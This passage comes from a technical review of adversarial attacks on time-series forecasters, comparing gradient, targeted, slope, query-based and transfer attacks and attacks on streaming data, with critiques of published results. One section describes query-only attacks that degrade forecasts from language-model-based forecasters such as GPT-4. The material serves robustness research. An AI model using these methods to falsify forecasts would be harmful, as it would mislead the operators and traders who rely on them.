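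In the results given earlier, BIM was a stronger attack than FGSM. Both had a budget of 0.2, and BIM took 200 steps of 0.001. The table compares how much each attack increased the RMSE.

| Forecaster | Household, FGSM | Household, BIM | Google, FGSM | Google, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 19.9% | 25.9% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| LSTM | 12.3% | 22.9% | 12.9% | 27.2% |
| GRU | 11.0% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 28.9% |

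BIM used 200 times as many gradients as FGSM and increased the error by 1.3 to 2.2 times as much. In tests on the LSTM and GRU, its advantage grew with the budget, because larger values of ε added little to the error from FGSM but kept increasing the error from BIM. This would be expected if the networks are close to linear only near the clean readings. On the household data, BIM perturbations that Mode and Hoque computed for one network also raised the RMSE of the others by 11.2% to 18.7%.

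BIM's 200 steps of 0.001 add up to 0.2, so a reading moves by the full budget only if every step goes in the same direction. Many readings probably moved less than under FGSM, which fits the finding that BIM's altered series stayed closer to the originals. Copying the printed pseudocode literally would not reproduce the reported damage, which makes sense only if the steps accumulate. The pseudocode adds each step to the clean series instead of the already altered one, so no reading could move by more than 0.001.

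Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, reached the opposite ranking. They attacked seven types of network on five regression datasets, with each network predicting one value from the previous 23, and concluded that FGSM was stronger than BIM and PGD. But on temperature, humidity and wind speed, FGSM and BIM gave RMSEs within 0.01 of each other for every network. Such near-ties are plausible for one-step forecasters that respond almost linearly.

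The electricity results are harder to explain. FGSM raised the LSTM's RMSE from 0.03 to 0.26, whereas BIM raised it only to 0.09. Galib and Bashyal suggest that BIM is weak because it starts from the original input, but FGSM starts there too. They tuned the budget and step size separately for each attack and model, with budgets from 0.1 to 0.3, so the two attacks may have had different budgets. A tester comparing methods should fix ε and give the iterative attacks enough steps to use all of it. If BIM still does much worse than FGSM, the most likely cause is an error in the set-up.

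### Aiming for a chosen forecast

To steer the forecast towards a target *t*, the attacker replaces *y* with *t* and reverses the sign of the step, so that the distance to the target shrinks:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₖ − α · sign(∇ₓℒ(*f*(*x*ₖ), *t*)))

Because the attacker chooses the target *t*, they no longer need to know the true future values, unless *t* contains them. The starting gradient is also nonzero as long as *t* differs from the clean forecast.

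Small steps matter more when an attacker is aiming for a nearby target than when the goal is maximum damage. If the attacker wants to move the four-reading forecaster from 0.437 to 0.450, one FGSM step with the full budget takes it to 0.492, further from the target than it started. BIM with α = 0.005 moves the forecast by 0.0055 at a time, reaches 0.448 after two steps and then hovers around the target. Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting*, found the same effect in LSTM forecasters of household power and Google's share price. In their attempt to cap part of the share-price forecast at a threshold, PGD succeeded, but FGSM pushed the forecast below the threshold.

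They tested three kinds of attack. A directional attack aims at *y* + |*y*| or *y* − |*y*|, where *y* is the model's own forecast, so it tries to double a positive forecast or reduce it to zero. An amplitude attack caps the forecast at a threshold. A temporal attack does either of these only within a chosen period. The directional targets were so distant that, at small budgets, FGSM and PGD both used all the change allowed and produced nearly the same forecasts.

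Govindarajulu and colleagues argue that targeted attacks are harder to detect because the errors they cause look more like the forecaster's ordinary errors. They compare the two sets of errors using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. On the household data, the statistic was 0.12 under the PGD amplitude attack, 0.70 under the attack that aimed to raise the whole forecast, and 1.0 under the untargeted attack. However, the amplitude attack clips only the peaks, so it is harder to detect partly because it changes fewer forecasts.

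### Scaling, flipping and drift in probabilistic forecasts

Some forecasters output a probability distribution for each step instead of a single number. The ones that Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked draw a random value from the first step's distribution, feed it back in as if it were a reading, and repeat this for each step to the end of the horizon. The final forecast is the average of many such runs. An attacker needs the gradient of that average, but it is not obvious how to differentiate through a random draw.

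The reparametrization method separates the randomness from the model. If the network predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, each draw is μ + ησ, where η is a random number that does not depend on the readings. The attacker draws all the values of η first and holds them fixed. Each run is then a deterministic function of the readings, and backpropagation gives its gradient.

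The alternative, the score-function method, weights each run's outcome by how the run's probability changes with the readings. It works without differentiating the outcome, but its estimates are noisy. In a test of attacks meant to change buy and sell decisions, reparametrization succeeded in 16% more cases than the score-function method at a perturbation norm of 0.1.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked an electricity forecaster that took 168 hourly readings and predicted the next 24 hours. The attack tried to make the forecast for the eighteenth hour 50% higher or lower than its clean value. With a perturbation norm of 1.0, the downward attack lowered the forecast by at least 20% in 70% of cases. A batch of 256 windows took about three hours on one graphics processor, or about 42 seconds per window, which is far slower than a simple gradient attack but not prohibitively slow for hourly data.

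The falsified forecasts often stayed near the clean forecast for the first few hours and then diverged from it. An attacker could also produce this drift deliberately by setting a target that departs from the clean forecast a little more at each step. An operator who compares only the first few hours of the forecast with incoming readings would not notice the drift until later.

The attack on share-price forecasts aimed to swap the expected winners and losers, so that a trader following the model would buy the wrong shares. Its targets mirrored each share's return around the average for all shares. A perturbation norm of 0.016, equivalent to changing one price in the window by 1.6% or 100 prices by 0.16% each, was enough to turn the trading strategy's gains into losses. However, the targets were computed from the true future returns, so an attacker would have to know those returns in advance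 to reproduce this result. The electricity attack needed only the model's own forecast.

### A chosen slope

A constant shift leaves the trend of a forecast unchanged, and an investor may care more about the trend than the level. Luszczynski therefore put the slope directly into the attacker's objective. With *m* for the slope of the forecast and positive constants *c* and *d*, the attack minimises:

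- *c* · exp(−*dm*) to tilt the forecast up
- *c* · exp(*dm*) to tilt it down
- *cm*² to flatten it

The General Slope Attack calculates the slope *m* from only the first and last predicted values. The Least-Squares Slope Attack uses the slope of the best-fitting line through all the predicted values.

Luszczynski attacked N-HiTS, a neural forecaster that combines predictions made at several time scales. The model used 100 days of prices to predict the next 20. Luszczynski trained it on ten years of daily prices for 360 companies in the S&P 500 index, then attacked the first 300 days of prices for 72 others. Averaging the overlapping forecasts gave one 200-day forecast for each share. The attack could change each price by up to 2% of the share's median price. It also passed gradients through the moving averages and other quantities that the model derives from prices, so these stayed consistent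 with the falsified series.

| Attack | MAE | Endpoint slope | Best-fit slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.0337 | 0.0222 |
| BIM | 3.38 | 0.0348 | 0.0239 |
| General Slope, up | 2.26 | 0.0676 | 0.0277 |
| General Slope, down | 2.23 | −0.0002 | 0.0175 |
| Least-Squares Slope, up | 2.49 | 0.0538 | 0.0496 |
| Least-Squares Slope, down | 2.71 | 0.0156 | −0.0050 |

Slopes are in dollars per day. The upward General Slope Attack doubled the predicted rise over the 200 days, from about $6.70 to $13.50, but raised the MAE by only 5%. BIM raised the MAE by 57% and hardly affected the slope. The slope attack would do more harm to a trader who buys on the predicted trend, but a tester who looked only at average error would rank BIM as the worse attack. With a smaller budget, changes of up to 0.5% still increased the endpoint slope by 30%.

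The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, and the gradient of *c* · exp(−*dm*) is a negative number times the gradient of *m*. The constants and the exponential therefore do not affect the perturbation, just as the size of the clean error does not affect it in one-step regression.

The flattening attack left an average endpoint slope of 0.0180, further from zero than the downward attack did. The strength of a penalty cannot affect a sign-based step, so this is probably not because the flattening attack's quadratic penalty was too weak, as Luszczynski suggests. A likelier reason is that the downward attack lowers every share's slope, while the flattening attack raises the negative ones, so their averages are not comparable.

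Luszczynski trained a small CNN to distinguish the falsified prices from real ones. It was right 52% of the time for the General Slope Attack and 56% for the Least-Squares version, compared with 50% for guessing. Other detector designs might do better. The attacker had access to the whole 300-day history, including prices that would not yet have existed when a live forecaster made its earlier predictions.

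### Frequency-domain losses

Many series repeat daily or weekly, and a forecast can match a target's average level without matching its repeating pattern. The discrete Fourier transform expresses a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies, which lets an attacker compare these patterns directly. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds such a comparison to the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, a method from image classification.

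C&W's objective combines the size of the perturbation with the distance to the target, and the attack minimises both together. It uses Adam, a standard training optimiser, so the sizes of the gradient entries matter as well as their signs. Fre-CW adds two frequency terms to the objective. One keeps the frequencies of the altered readings close to those of the clean readings, to avoid a suspicious jitter. The other brings the frequencies of the forecast closer to those of the target. A weight between 0 and 1 balances the frequency terms against the original objective.

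Feng and colleagues attacked PatchTST, which uses the transformer architecture behind large language models, and DLinear, a linear model. Both predicted 96 time steps ahead on six public datasets covering electricity transformers, weather and electricity use. The budget was 0.25 on normalised data, the optimiser ran for up to 100 steps, and the target was the true future plus 10% of its absolute value. The table gives the MAE between PatchTST's forecast and the target on three of the datasets, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

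| Dataset | No attack | FGSM | PGD | C&W | Fre-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (transformers, hourly) | 0.420 | 0.359 | 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
| ETTm1 (transformers, every 15 minutes) | 0.358 | 0.264 | 0.262 | 0.210 | 0.198 |
| Weather | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.086 |

Fre-CW came closest to the target on all six datasets with both forecasters. On PatchTST, however, most of its lead over PGD came from switching to C&W. Adding the frequency terms reduced the distance by a further 0.007 to 0.016, which was more than the reduction from the switch only on ETTh1.

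This target lies so near the truth that an attack can approach it by correcting the forecaster's own mistakes, so coming close to it does not demonstrate harm. On ETTh2, a second hourly transformer dataset, PatchTST's clean forecasts missed the truth by 0.336 on average, and after Fre-CW they were 0.250 from the target. The target differs from the truth by a tenth of the average absolute value of the series, so the attacked forecasts must have been more accurate than the clean ones unless that average exceeds 0.86. The average is about 0.80 for normally distributed data with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The experiment shows that an attacker who knows the future values can control the forecast closely, but a test of harm needs a target well away from the truth.

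Feng and colleagues also tested PatchTST against untargeted attacks, where a higher error means more damage. On ETTh2, Fre-CW raised the MAE from 0.336 to 0.552, while PGD raised it to 0.514. On ETTh1, Fre-CW raised the MAE from 0.405 to 0.498, less than FGSM (0.517) or PGD (0.531). Feng and colleagues write that Fre-CW beat both older attacks, but their figures support this only on ETTh2.

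## Attacking without access to the model's internals

Keeping a forecaster's parameters private does not rule out an attack, even though all the attacks in the previous section need a gradient. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of image classifiers, distinguishes two methods that an attacker can use without the parameters. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and applies it to the target without querying it. In a query attack, the attacker submits altered inputs to the target and uses its outputs to choose the next change.

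### Borrowing a gradient from a surrogate

A surrogate does not have to match the target closely. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the surrogate needs to be right only about which way to push each reading. For two linear forecasters, with weights *w*ᵢ in the target and *v*ᵢ in the surrogate, the attack shifts the target's forecast by:

ε · Σ *w*ᵢ · sign(*v*ᵢ)

Readings for which the signs match add to the shift, and the others subtract from it. The four-input forecaster in the previous section had weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, ordered from the latest reading to the oldest, and a budget of 0.05. If the surrogate has the wrong sign only for the oldest reading, the shift falls from 0.055 to 0.045. If it has the wrong sign only for the latest, the forecast moves by 0.005 in the opposite direction.

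Transfer should therefore work best between models that have learned to use recent readings in the same way. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, recommend training the surrogate on the target's own training data and, ideally, giving it a similar architecture. Mode and Hoque trained three networks with different architectures on the same household data. Perturbations computed on one network raised the errors of the others, though by less than direct attacks did.

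Transfer seems to be much weaker between foundation models, which are large pretrained forecasters such as TimesFM. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found weak transfer in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* and concluded that each model has its own failure modes. The models differ in both architecture and training data, so the result does not show which affects transfer more.

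An attacker without the training data can train a surrogate model on the target's published forecasts. A forecaster that publishes every minute supplies 1,440 examples a day.

### Estimating good changes from queries

Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates the gradient by changing one reading at a time. It raises reading *i* by a small amount *h*, then lowers it by the same amount, and compares the errors:

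∂ℒ/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ [ℒ(*x* + *h***e**ᵢ) − ℒ(*x* − *h***e**ᵢ)] / 2*h*

Here **e**ᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position *i*. Each reading takes two queries, so a window of 96 values takes 192, and a ten-step BIM attack built on these estimates takes 1,920.

The zero-gradient problem can appear here too. If the attacker uses the clean forecast in place of the true value, raising or lowering a reading by the same amount moves a linear one-step forecast equally far from that reference, so the two errors are equal and the estimated gradient is zero. The attacker can avoid this by estimating the gradient of the forecast instead of the error. For a linear forecaster, the attacker can work out every weight from 97 queries, one clean and one for each of the 96 readings, and needs no further queries for later windows.

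The Simple Black-box Attack (SimBA) uses trial and error instead of estimating a gradient. It picks a direction at random from a set of mutually perpendicular ones, such as "change only the 17:45 reading", and tries a step along it. If the error grows, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it leaves the window as it was and tries another direction.

On the four-input forecaster, SimBA might first raise the latest reading by 0.05, which moves the forecast up by 0.03. Raising the next two readings moves it further up. Raising the oldest reading would move the forecast back towards its clean value, so SimBA lowers that reading instead and reaches the same perturbation as FGSM. The attack takes five trial queries plus one for the clean forecast. If the clean forecast is the reference, SimBA keeps whichever change it tries first, and that change determines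 whether the attack pushes the forecast up or down.

| Method | Queries for a window of 96 values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO, one full estimate | 192 | Approximate gradient |
| ZOO, ten steps | 1,920 | Approximate BIM attack |
| SimBA, one pass over every reading | 97 to 193 | Completed perturbation |

These counts are for an attacker who can submit any window and see the forecast. A live forecaster normally produces one forecast per time step, from the window it receives. An attacker who can reach it only through that feed would need more than three hours to make 192 queries on data recorded every minute, and eight days on hourly data. By then the window would contain different readings. Query attacks are therefore a threat mainly when the attacker can query the same model another way, such as through a commercial forecasting service that accepts any customer's data.

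### Six foundation models under attack

Zhang and colleagues compared white-box and query attacks on six foundation models: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. The figures below come from the first version of their study (May 2025). The main tests used eight datasets, including electricity, solar power, traffic and retail sales, with 128 readings as input.

The attacker faced two limits at once:

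‖δ‖₀ ≤ *rL* and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

*L* is the length of the window and *r* is the share of readings the attacker may change. With *r* = 0.25, the attacker could change at most 32 of the 128 readings, each by no more than ε on a normalised scale. Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over the 16 combinations of *r* and ε, each set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

They measured harm by the relative error deviation (RED), the change in error as a proportion of the clean error:

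RED = (*E*_attacked − *E*_clean) / *E*_clean

*E* is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values. A RED of 0 means no change, and 1 means the error has doubled. For targeted attacks, *E* is the distance from the target and the sign is reversed, so 1 means the forecast has reached the target and a negative score means it has moved further away.

RED can exaggerate the harm to an accurate model. Under the white-box attack, TimesFM's RED was 30.3 on US births and 14.6 on a cloud computing dataset. But its clean error was about 0.02 on births and 0.91 on the cloud data, so its error under attack was roughly 0.6 on births and 14 on the cloud data, more than twenty times as high.

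The white-box attack was PGD with 300 steps. It used the model's clean forecast as the reference, so it needed no knowledge of the future. With this reference, the gradient is zero at the clean window, and the printed update rule doesn't include a random start to avoid this. The large errors in TimesFM's forecasts show that the attack did leave the clean window. An unreported random start could have caused this, as could tiny numerical differences between two runs of the model, because the sign function turns even a tiny gradient into a full step. Anyone repeating the test should specify a random start and check that the loss rises from zero.

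The table gives the average RED over the eight datasets.

| Model | PGD (white-box) | SimBA (queries only) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 | 2.24 |
| Moirai | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| UniTS | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| TabPFN-TS | Not applicable | 1.35 |
| Chronos | Not applicable | 0.43 |

SimBA, which doesn't use the gradient, added about 93% less error than PGD on TimesFM and 57% less on Moirai. It still more than tripled TimesFM's error, a worse result than PGD produced on any other model. Chronos and TabPFN-TS have no PGD results because they sort readings into discrete bins, so an attacker can't compute an ordinary gradient even with the model's parameters. SimBA more than doubled TabPFN-TS's error despite the binning.

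On TimeMoE, SimBA did more harm than PGD on all eight datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model disrupts gradients because it routes each input through only some of its smaller networks. But a white-box attacker can also run SimBA, so TimeMoE's low PGD score reflects a weakness in the attack and should not count as robustness. Anand and Pappas similarly found that a model-free attack caused at least 33% more MAE than PGD with a small step size.

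ZOO was the weakest of the three attacks, perhaps because it had only 500 queries. Those allowed 250 single-reading estimates, fewer than two for each of the 128 readings, whereas PGD had 300 full gradients. SimBA did the most harm when its directions were wavelets, which each cover a limited stretch of the window, and the least when they were smooth waves that span the whole window.

Hiding the model's internals protected TimesFM less than Moirai against targeted attacks. When the target was half the clean forecast, PGD closed 70% of the distance on TimesFM and SimBA closed 61%. On Moirai, they closed 60% and 16%. Attacks that tried to shift only part of the forecast did worse, and some scores were strongly negative, meaning the forecast moved away from the target. UniTS's forecasts ended up about seven times as far from one target as they had started. An attack could avoid negative scores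 by keeping the clean window whenever it found no improvement, so these scores reflect the attacks more than the models.

Several other findings bear on how exposed a given forecaster is:

- **Context length.** Extending the window from 128 to 512 readings increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold, with *r* and ε both at 0.5. Because *r* is a share, the attacker could also change 256 readings instead of 64.
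- **Model size.** Larger versions of a model were generally more vulnerable to PGD. TimesFM was an exception, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger version's poorer clean accuracy, which lowers its RED. Size had no consistent effect under SimBA.
- **Position in the window.** The readings with the largest gradients were mostly near the end of the window. This favours a live attacker, who can alter only the newest reading.

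Zhang and colleagues also found that the models with the best clean forecasts were often more vulnerable. *TS-Fault* (2026) reports a similar pattern for faults that no attacker designed. Of the 21 forecasters it compared, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were among the most accurate on clean data but had the largest increases in error. Chronos and Moirai had held up fairly well against SimBA, so a good result against one kind of disturbance is weak evidence of robustness to another.

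### Training a model to imitate a slow search

Searching for a new perturbation in every window takes many queries and may take too long for live use. In *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to imitate such a search. They started from nVITA, which searches for the few values in a window that do the most harm when changed. It keeps a population of candidate changes, combines and mutates them, and retains those that cause larger errors. Xiao and colleagues used the simplest version, which changes one value per window.

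They ran the search on 100 windows and recorded which value it changed and by how much. They then trained the network to predict both from the clean window, so that it could attack new windows without querying the forecaster. They tested it on 150 other windows from each of four datasets. The table shows the results for German electricity consumption at the largest budget, about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Error is measured as root relative squared error, where a score of 1 is no better than always predicting the average.

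| Forecaster | Clean | Learned attack | Learned attack, enlarged 1.75 times | Search | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.591 | 0.705 | 0.848 | 0.917 | 1.298 |
| GRU | 0.541 | 0.620 | 0.769 | 0.883 | 1.134 |
| LSTM | 0.557 | 0.659 | 0.861 | 0.790 | 0.986 |

At its normal size, the learned attack increased error by only 23% to 44% as much as the search did, although Xiao and colleagues call their performance comparable. The enlarged version came closer, and beat the search on the LSTM, but it could exceed the size limit applied to the search. FGSM increased error more than either the learned attack or the search, partly because it could change every value in the window.

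The learned attack also fails on some data. Neither it nor the search had much effect on an oil-price series. On that series and an exchange-rate series, the network picked the same value as the search at most 20% of the time. Networks trained on attacks against the GRU worked about equally well against the LSTM, and vice versa, but those trained on attacks against the CNN did worse against the GRU and LSTM.

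The learned attack's main advantage is speed. It took less than one second per window, while the search took between 3.5 and 16 seconds, depending on the dataset. It may not save queries, however. With 15 candidates and up to 60 rounds, the search may need around 900 queries per window, so preparing 100 training examples could take 90,000. The learned attack therefore saves queries only if the attacker plans to alter many more than 100 windows.

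Baronov and colleagues use a similar approach against time-series classifiers. Their generator needs no gradients at the time of attack, but training it requires gradients from the target. One version learns by backpropagating through the target, and another learns to reproduce perturbations that a gradient attack has computed. An attacker who never has access to the target's parameters would have to train the generator on a surrogate model.

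### Forecasters built on language models

Some forecasters are language models that receive the readings as text and continue the sequence. Many run on a company's servers, so outsiders can query but not inspect them. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked several of these language models and TimeGPT, a commercial model pretrained on time series. Each model took 96 values and predicted the next 48. The attacker could change each input value by up to 2% of the dataset's mean and had no access to the parameters, training data or future values.

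The attack, Directional Gradient Approximation (DGA), tries to make the forecast resemble random noise *t* with the same mean and spread as the input. It adds a small random signal θ to the window and measures whether the forecast moves towards that target:

*g* = [ℒ(*f*(*x* + θ), *t*) − ℒ(*f*(*x*), *t*)] / θ

The attacker then moves each reading up or down by ε, depending on the sign of its entry in *g*. The printed formula adds this step, but it should subtract it to move the forecast toward the target. The fraction's numerator is a single number, so the signs of *g* either all match those of θ or are all reversed. DGA therefore tries one random pattern and uses either that pattern or its negative. This takes only two queries but provides far less information than ZOO's 192. On a linear forecaster with 96 weights of equal size, a random pattern typically moves the forecast about a tenth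 as far as FGSM would.

The table shows the average increase in MAE over five datasets, with the increase from random noise of the same intensity for comparison. The last two models are smaller forecasters trained on each dataset.

| Forecaster | Random noise | DGA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11% | 30% |
| TimeGPT | 3% | 25% |
| iTransformer | 6% | 10% |
| TimesNet | 1% | 4% |

DGA did more harm than noise in 37 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset that Liu and colleagues tested. They conclude that forecasters based on language models are generally less robust than the smaller ones. The harm varied widely between datasets, however, with TimeGPT's MAE rising by 65% on weather data and 51% on exchange rates but by no more than about 5% on the other three. If a model is nearly linear, choosing between two mirror-image patterns would not normally give DGA such a large advantage over noise.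 Language models may respond less smoothly, or the experiments may have repeated DGA's step.

GPT-4 is an old model, so these figures may not apply to current models. They are also a weak test of query-based attacks, because an attacker willing to make a few hundred queries per window could use ZOO or SimBA instead.

Changing all 96 readings is hard in practice, so *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting* limits the attack to a few time steps. As a defense, *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) proposes a detector for energy forecasters of this type.

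### What secrecy buys

An operator who runs a downloadable model such as TimesFM unchanged gains no protection from secrecy, because an attacker can download the same model. Retraining it on private data helps, but the public original may still be a good surrogate because the retrained model started from its parameters. Attacks transfer weakly between unrelated foundation models, but this may not hold between a model and its retrained version, so an operator should test that case directly.

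If the parameters are private but outsiders can submit windows, their attacks become weaker and slower. The operator can also limit the number of queries. A cap of a few dozen forecasts per customer per day would delay a 192-query estimate by several days, but it would not stop DGA, which needs two queries, or an attacker who trains a surrogate on forecasts collected over months.

Keeping a model's internals secret protects it best when outsiders can neither query the model nor obtain similar training data. Even then, a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. PGD did poorly against TimeMoE, so the model would have looked robust to a tester who had not also tried SimBA.

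To estimate how much secrecy protects a particular forecaster, a tester can run the strongest available white-box attack, then repeat the test with the same budget but only the data and queries an outsider could obtain. The estimate is the difference in harm between the two attacks. The protection will shrink if someone finds a better black-box attack or the parameters leak.

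## Keeping the perturbation valid as data arrive

An attacker working with recorded data can compute a separate perturbation for every look-back window. On a live stream this usually fails, because neighbouring windows share readings and each reading can have only one value. A valid attack must choose one false value for each reading before later readings arrive.

### Two windows, two false values

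The three-reading toy forecaster from the first section multiplies the latest reading by 1.5, the one before by −0.8 and the oldest by 0.3. Suppose the attacker wants to raise two successive forecasts and can change each reading by up to 0.1 kW. The table gives the best changes for each window when the attacker treats the two windows separately.

| | 18:01 | 18:02 | 18:03 | 18:04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
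| First window | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | |
| Second window | | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Both windows contain the 18:02 and 18:03 readings, and the best change to those readings for one window is the opposite of the best change for the other. Calculated separately, each perturbation raises its own window's forecast by 0.26 kW, for a total of 0.52 kW, but no single series of readings could produce both increases.

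When changes to a shared reading conflict, the attacker can pick one of them at random. The changes to the shared readings then cancel out on average, and the expected total increase is 0.18 kW.

The attacker does better by adding up each reading's effect on both forecasts. Raising the 18:02 reading lowers the first forecast by 0.8 times the change and raises the second by 0.3 times the change. The net effect is −0.5, so the attacker should lower this reading. For the 18:03 reading, the net effect is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, so the attacker should raise it. Choosing each change this way raises the first forecast by 0.26 kW and the second by 0.04 kW. This total of 0.30 kW is the most that any valid perturbation can achieve within this budget, and it is little more than half the total from the window-by-window calculation.

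### Adding gradients across windows

Su and colleagues built an attack on this kind of addition, the Timestamp-wise Gradient Accumulation Method (TGAM). It keeps one change *p*ₜ for each reading *v*ₜ in the whole series. To update that change, it adds up the gradients from every window that contains the reading:

*g*ₜ = Σᵢ ∂ℒ(*f*(*x*ᵢ + δᵢ), *y*ᵢ) / ∂*v*ₜ

Here *x*ᵢ is one of those windows, *y*ᵢ holds the true values that follow it, and δᵢ is the part of the current perturbation inside it. Backpropagating through a window once gives the gradient for every reading in it, so the attacker can store these gradients and, for each reading, add up the entries from all the windows that contain it. Each round needs one gradient computation per window, the same as BIM.

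With squared error, a window has more influence on the attack if its forecast is already further from the truth. Suppose the toy forecaster's first and second forecasts are 0.1 and 0.3 kW too high. The second window outweighs the first on both shared readings, so the attacker raises the 18:02 reading and lowers the 18:03 one. This increases the second forecast's error from 0.3 to 0.56 kW, but the first forecast only moves from 0.1 kW too high to 0.1 kW too low, so its error stays the same size.

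The full attack, MI-TGAM, adds the momentum term from MI-FGSM:

ωₜ ← μωₜ + *g*ₜ / ‖*g*ₜ‖₁

*p*ₜ ← clip(*p*ₜ + α · |*v*ₜ| · sign(ωₜ))

The clip operation keeps each change within ε|*v*ₜ|, a fixed percentage of the reading. For a series with a single variable, *g*ₜ divided by its own size is always +1 or −1. With μ = 1, as in the experiments, ωₜ is then the number of rounds that favoured raising the reading minus the number that favoured lowering it. Su and colleagues print *v*ₜ in the update, where the version above has |*v*ₜ|. The absolute value is needed because negative readings, which are common in standardised data, would otherwise move in the wrong direction.

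The tests used four neural forecasters with different architectures: FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet and iTransformer. Each took 96 values and predicted the next 96. The attacker could change each input value by up to 10% and ran ten rounds. The table shows the increase in MSE, averaged across the four forecasters. In the transfer tests, the attacker computed the changes on one forecaster and used them to attack the other three.

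| Dataset | MI-TGAM, white-box | Best other attack, white-box | MI-TGAM, transfer | Best other attack, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT (electricity transformers) | 10.9% | 6.4% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Electricity use | 25.7% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| Road traffic | 9.5% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

iTransformer accounts for much of the 25.7%. Its MSE rose by 55.6% on the electricity data, while the MSE of the other three forecasters rose by 14.8% to 24.2%.

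The eight competing attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD, MI-FGSM and four designed for forecasters. All of them treat windows separately, so they can make conflicting changes to the same reading. Su and colleagues resolved these conflicts by choosing one of the changes at random for each reading. The toy example shows how much this can weaken an attack. Averaging the changes or taking the majority direction would have made the comparison fairer. MI-TGAM's lead shows that adding gradients works better than choosing at random, but a majority vote might have closed part of the gap.

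A further test on the traffic data measured how much an attack weakens when each reading must keep the same false value across windows. When FGSM could give a reading a different false value in each window, it raised TimesNet's MSE by 85.9%. After the random choice, the same attack raised it by only 3.8%, while MI-TGAM raised it by 15.5%. A tester who attacked each window separately would have reported more than five times the increase in error caused by MI-TGAM, the strongest valid attack in the comparison. The test covered one forecaster on one dataset, so the ratio may be quite different elsewhere. Still, published results from window-by-window attacks probably overstate the danger to live systems by a wide margin.

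Su and colleagues varied the window length from 48 to 120 readings, using SegRNN on the ETT data, and found that longer windows weakened every attack they compared. They attribute this to the extra context the forecaster has. Another possible reason is that each reading belongs to more windows when the windows are longer, so there are more conflicts to resolve. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite for TimesFM and other foundation models, where lengthening the window made PGD much more harmful.

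### Consistent changes that still depend on the future

MI-TGAM gives each reading a single false value, but it cannot run on a live stream because it needs future data. The sum *g*ₜ includes the window that begins at reading *t* and ends 95 steps later, and the true values that follow that window extend another 96 steps. In the first round, the change to one reading therefore depends on data from up to 191 steps ahead, or almost eight days on the hourly ETT data. Each later round can reach another 95 steps ahead, because it also uses the changes that the previous round made to later readings.

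The results are best read as an estimate of what an attacker who knows future values could do with a consistent perturbation. They are not a strict upper bound, because gradient methods do not always find the worst perturbation. An online attacker would have to replace the unknown values with something else, such as a forecast of the stream, which would weaken the attack.

### Imitating an attack that sees everything

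Gong and colleagues made the first attempt at this problem in 2019, on a speech classifier that recognised ten spoken commands in one-second recordings. The attacker could add five bursts of noise, each 0.01 seconds long, and had to decide when to play them while the person was still speaking.

Gong and colleagues solve this by training an online attack to imitate an offline one. The offline attack, which they call the expert, has the complete recording and searches for the five best moments to play a burst. It keeps a population of ten candidate answers and improves them over 75 rounds, querying the classifier for each candidate. They ran this search on thousands of recordings, then trained a recurrent network to predict the expert's answer from only the part of the recording heard so far. During an attack, the network updates its prediction every 0.01 seconds, and a burst plays as soon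 as the predicted moment arrives.

With the loudest noise, the online attack changed the recognised command in 43.5% of recordings, compared with 90.5% for the expert. At most noise levels, its success rate was 30% to 50% of the expert's.

Not knowing the future explains little of this gap. The online attack's bursts were on average 0.1135 seconds away from the expert's choice, and the network's predictions were still off by 0.1091 seconds when it was given the whole recording. Most of the error therefore came from imperfect imitation. Gong and colleagues attribute this partly to the expert's random search, which is hard to learn because it can give different answers for the same recording. Someone attacking a forecaster could avoid this problem by imitating a gradient attack without a random start, which always gives the same answer for the same input.

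The method is also better suited to a classifier that makes a single decision at the end than to a forecaster that produces a new number every minute. A false meter reading affects the next forecast and many later ones, so the attacker has to weigh all these effects together.

### Splitting the objective into present and future

Joe and colleagues wrote down that trade-off for recurrent networks. At step *t*, the attacker chooses the current change δₜ to minimise a sum of two parts:

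ℒₜ(δₜ) + Σᵢ ℒᵢ(δₜ, δₜ₊₁, …, δᵢ), for *i* = *t* + 1, …, *L*

Each loss ℒᵢ measures how far the output at step *i* is from the attacker's target, and *L* is the last step of the sequence. The first part is the current loss, which the attacker can compute. The second is the future loss, which also depends on inputs that have not arrived. The current change affects both parts because the network carries it forward in its memory. In a forecaster with a look-back window, the change also affects later outputs until the altered reading drops out of the window.

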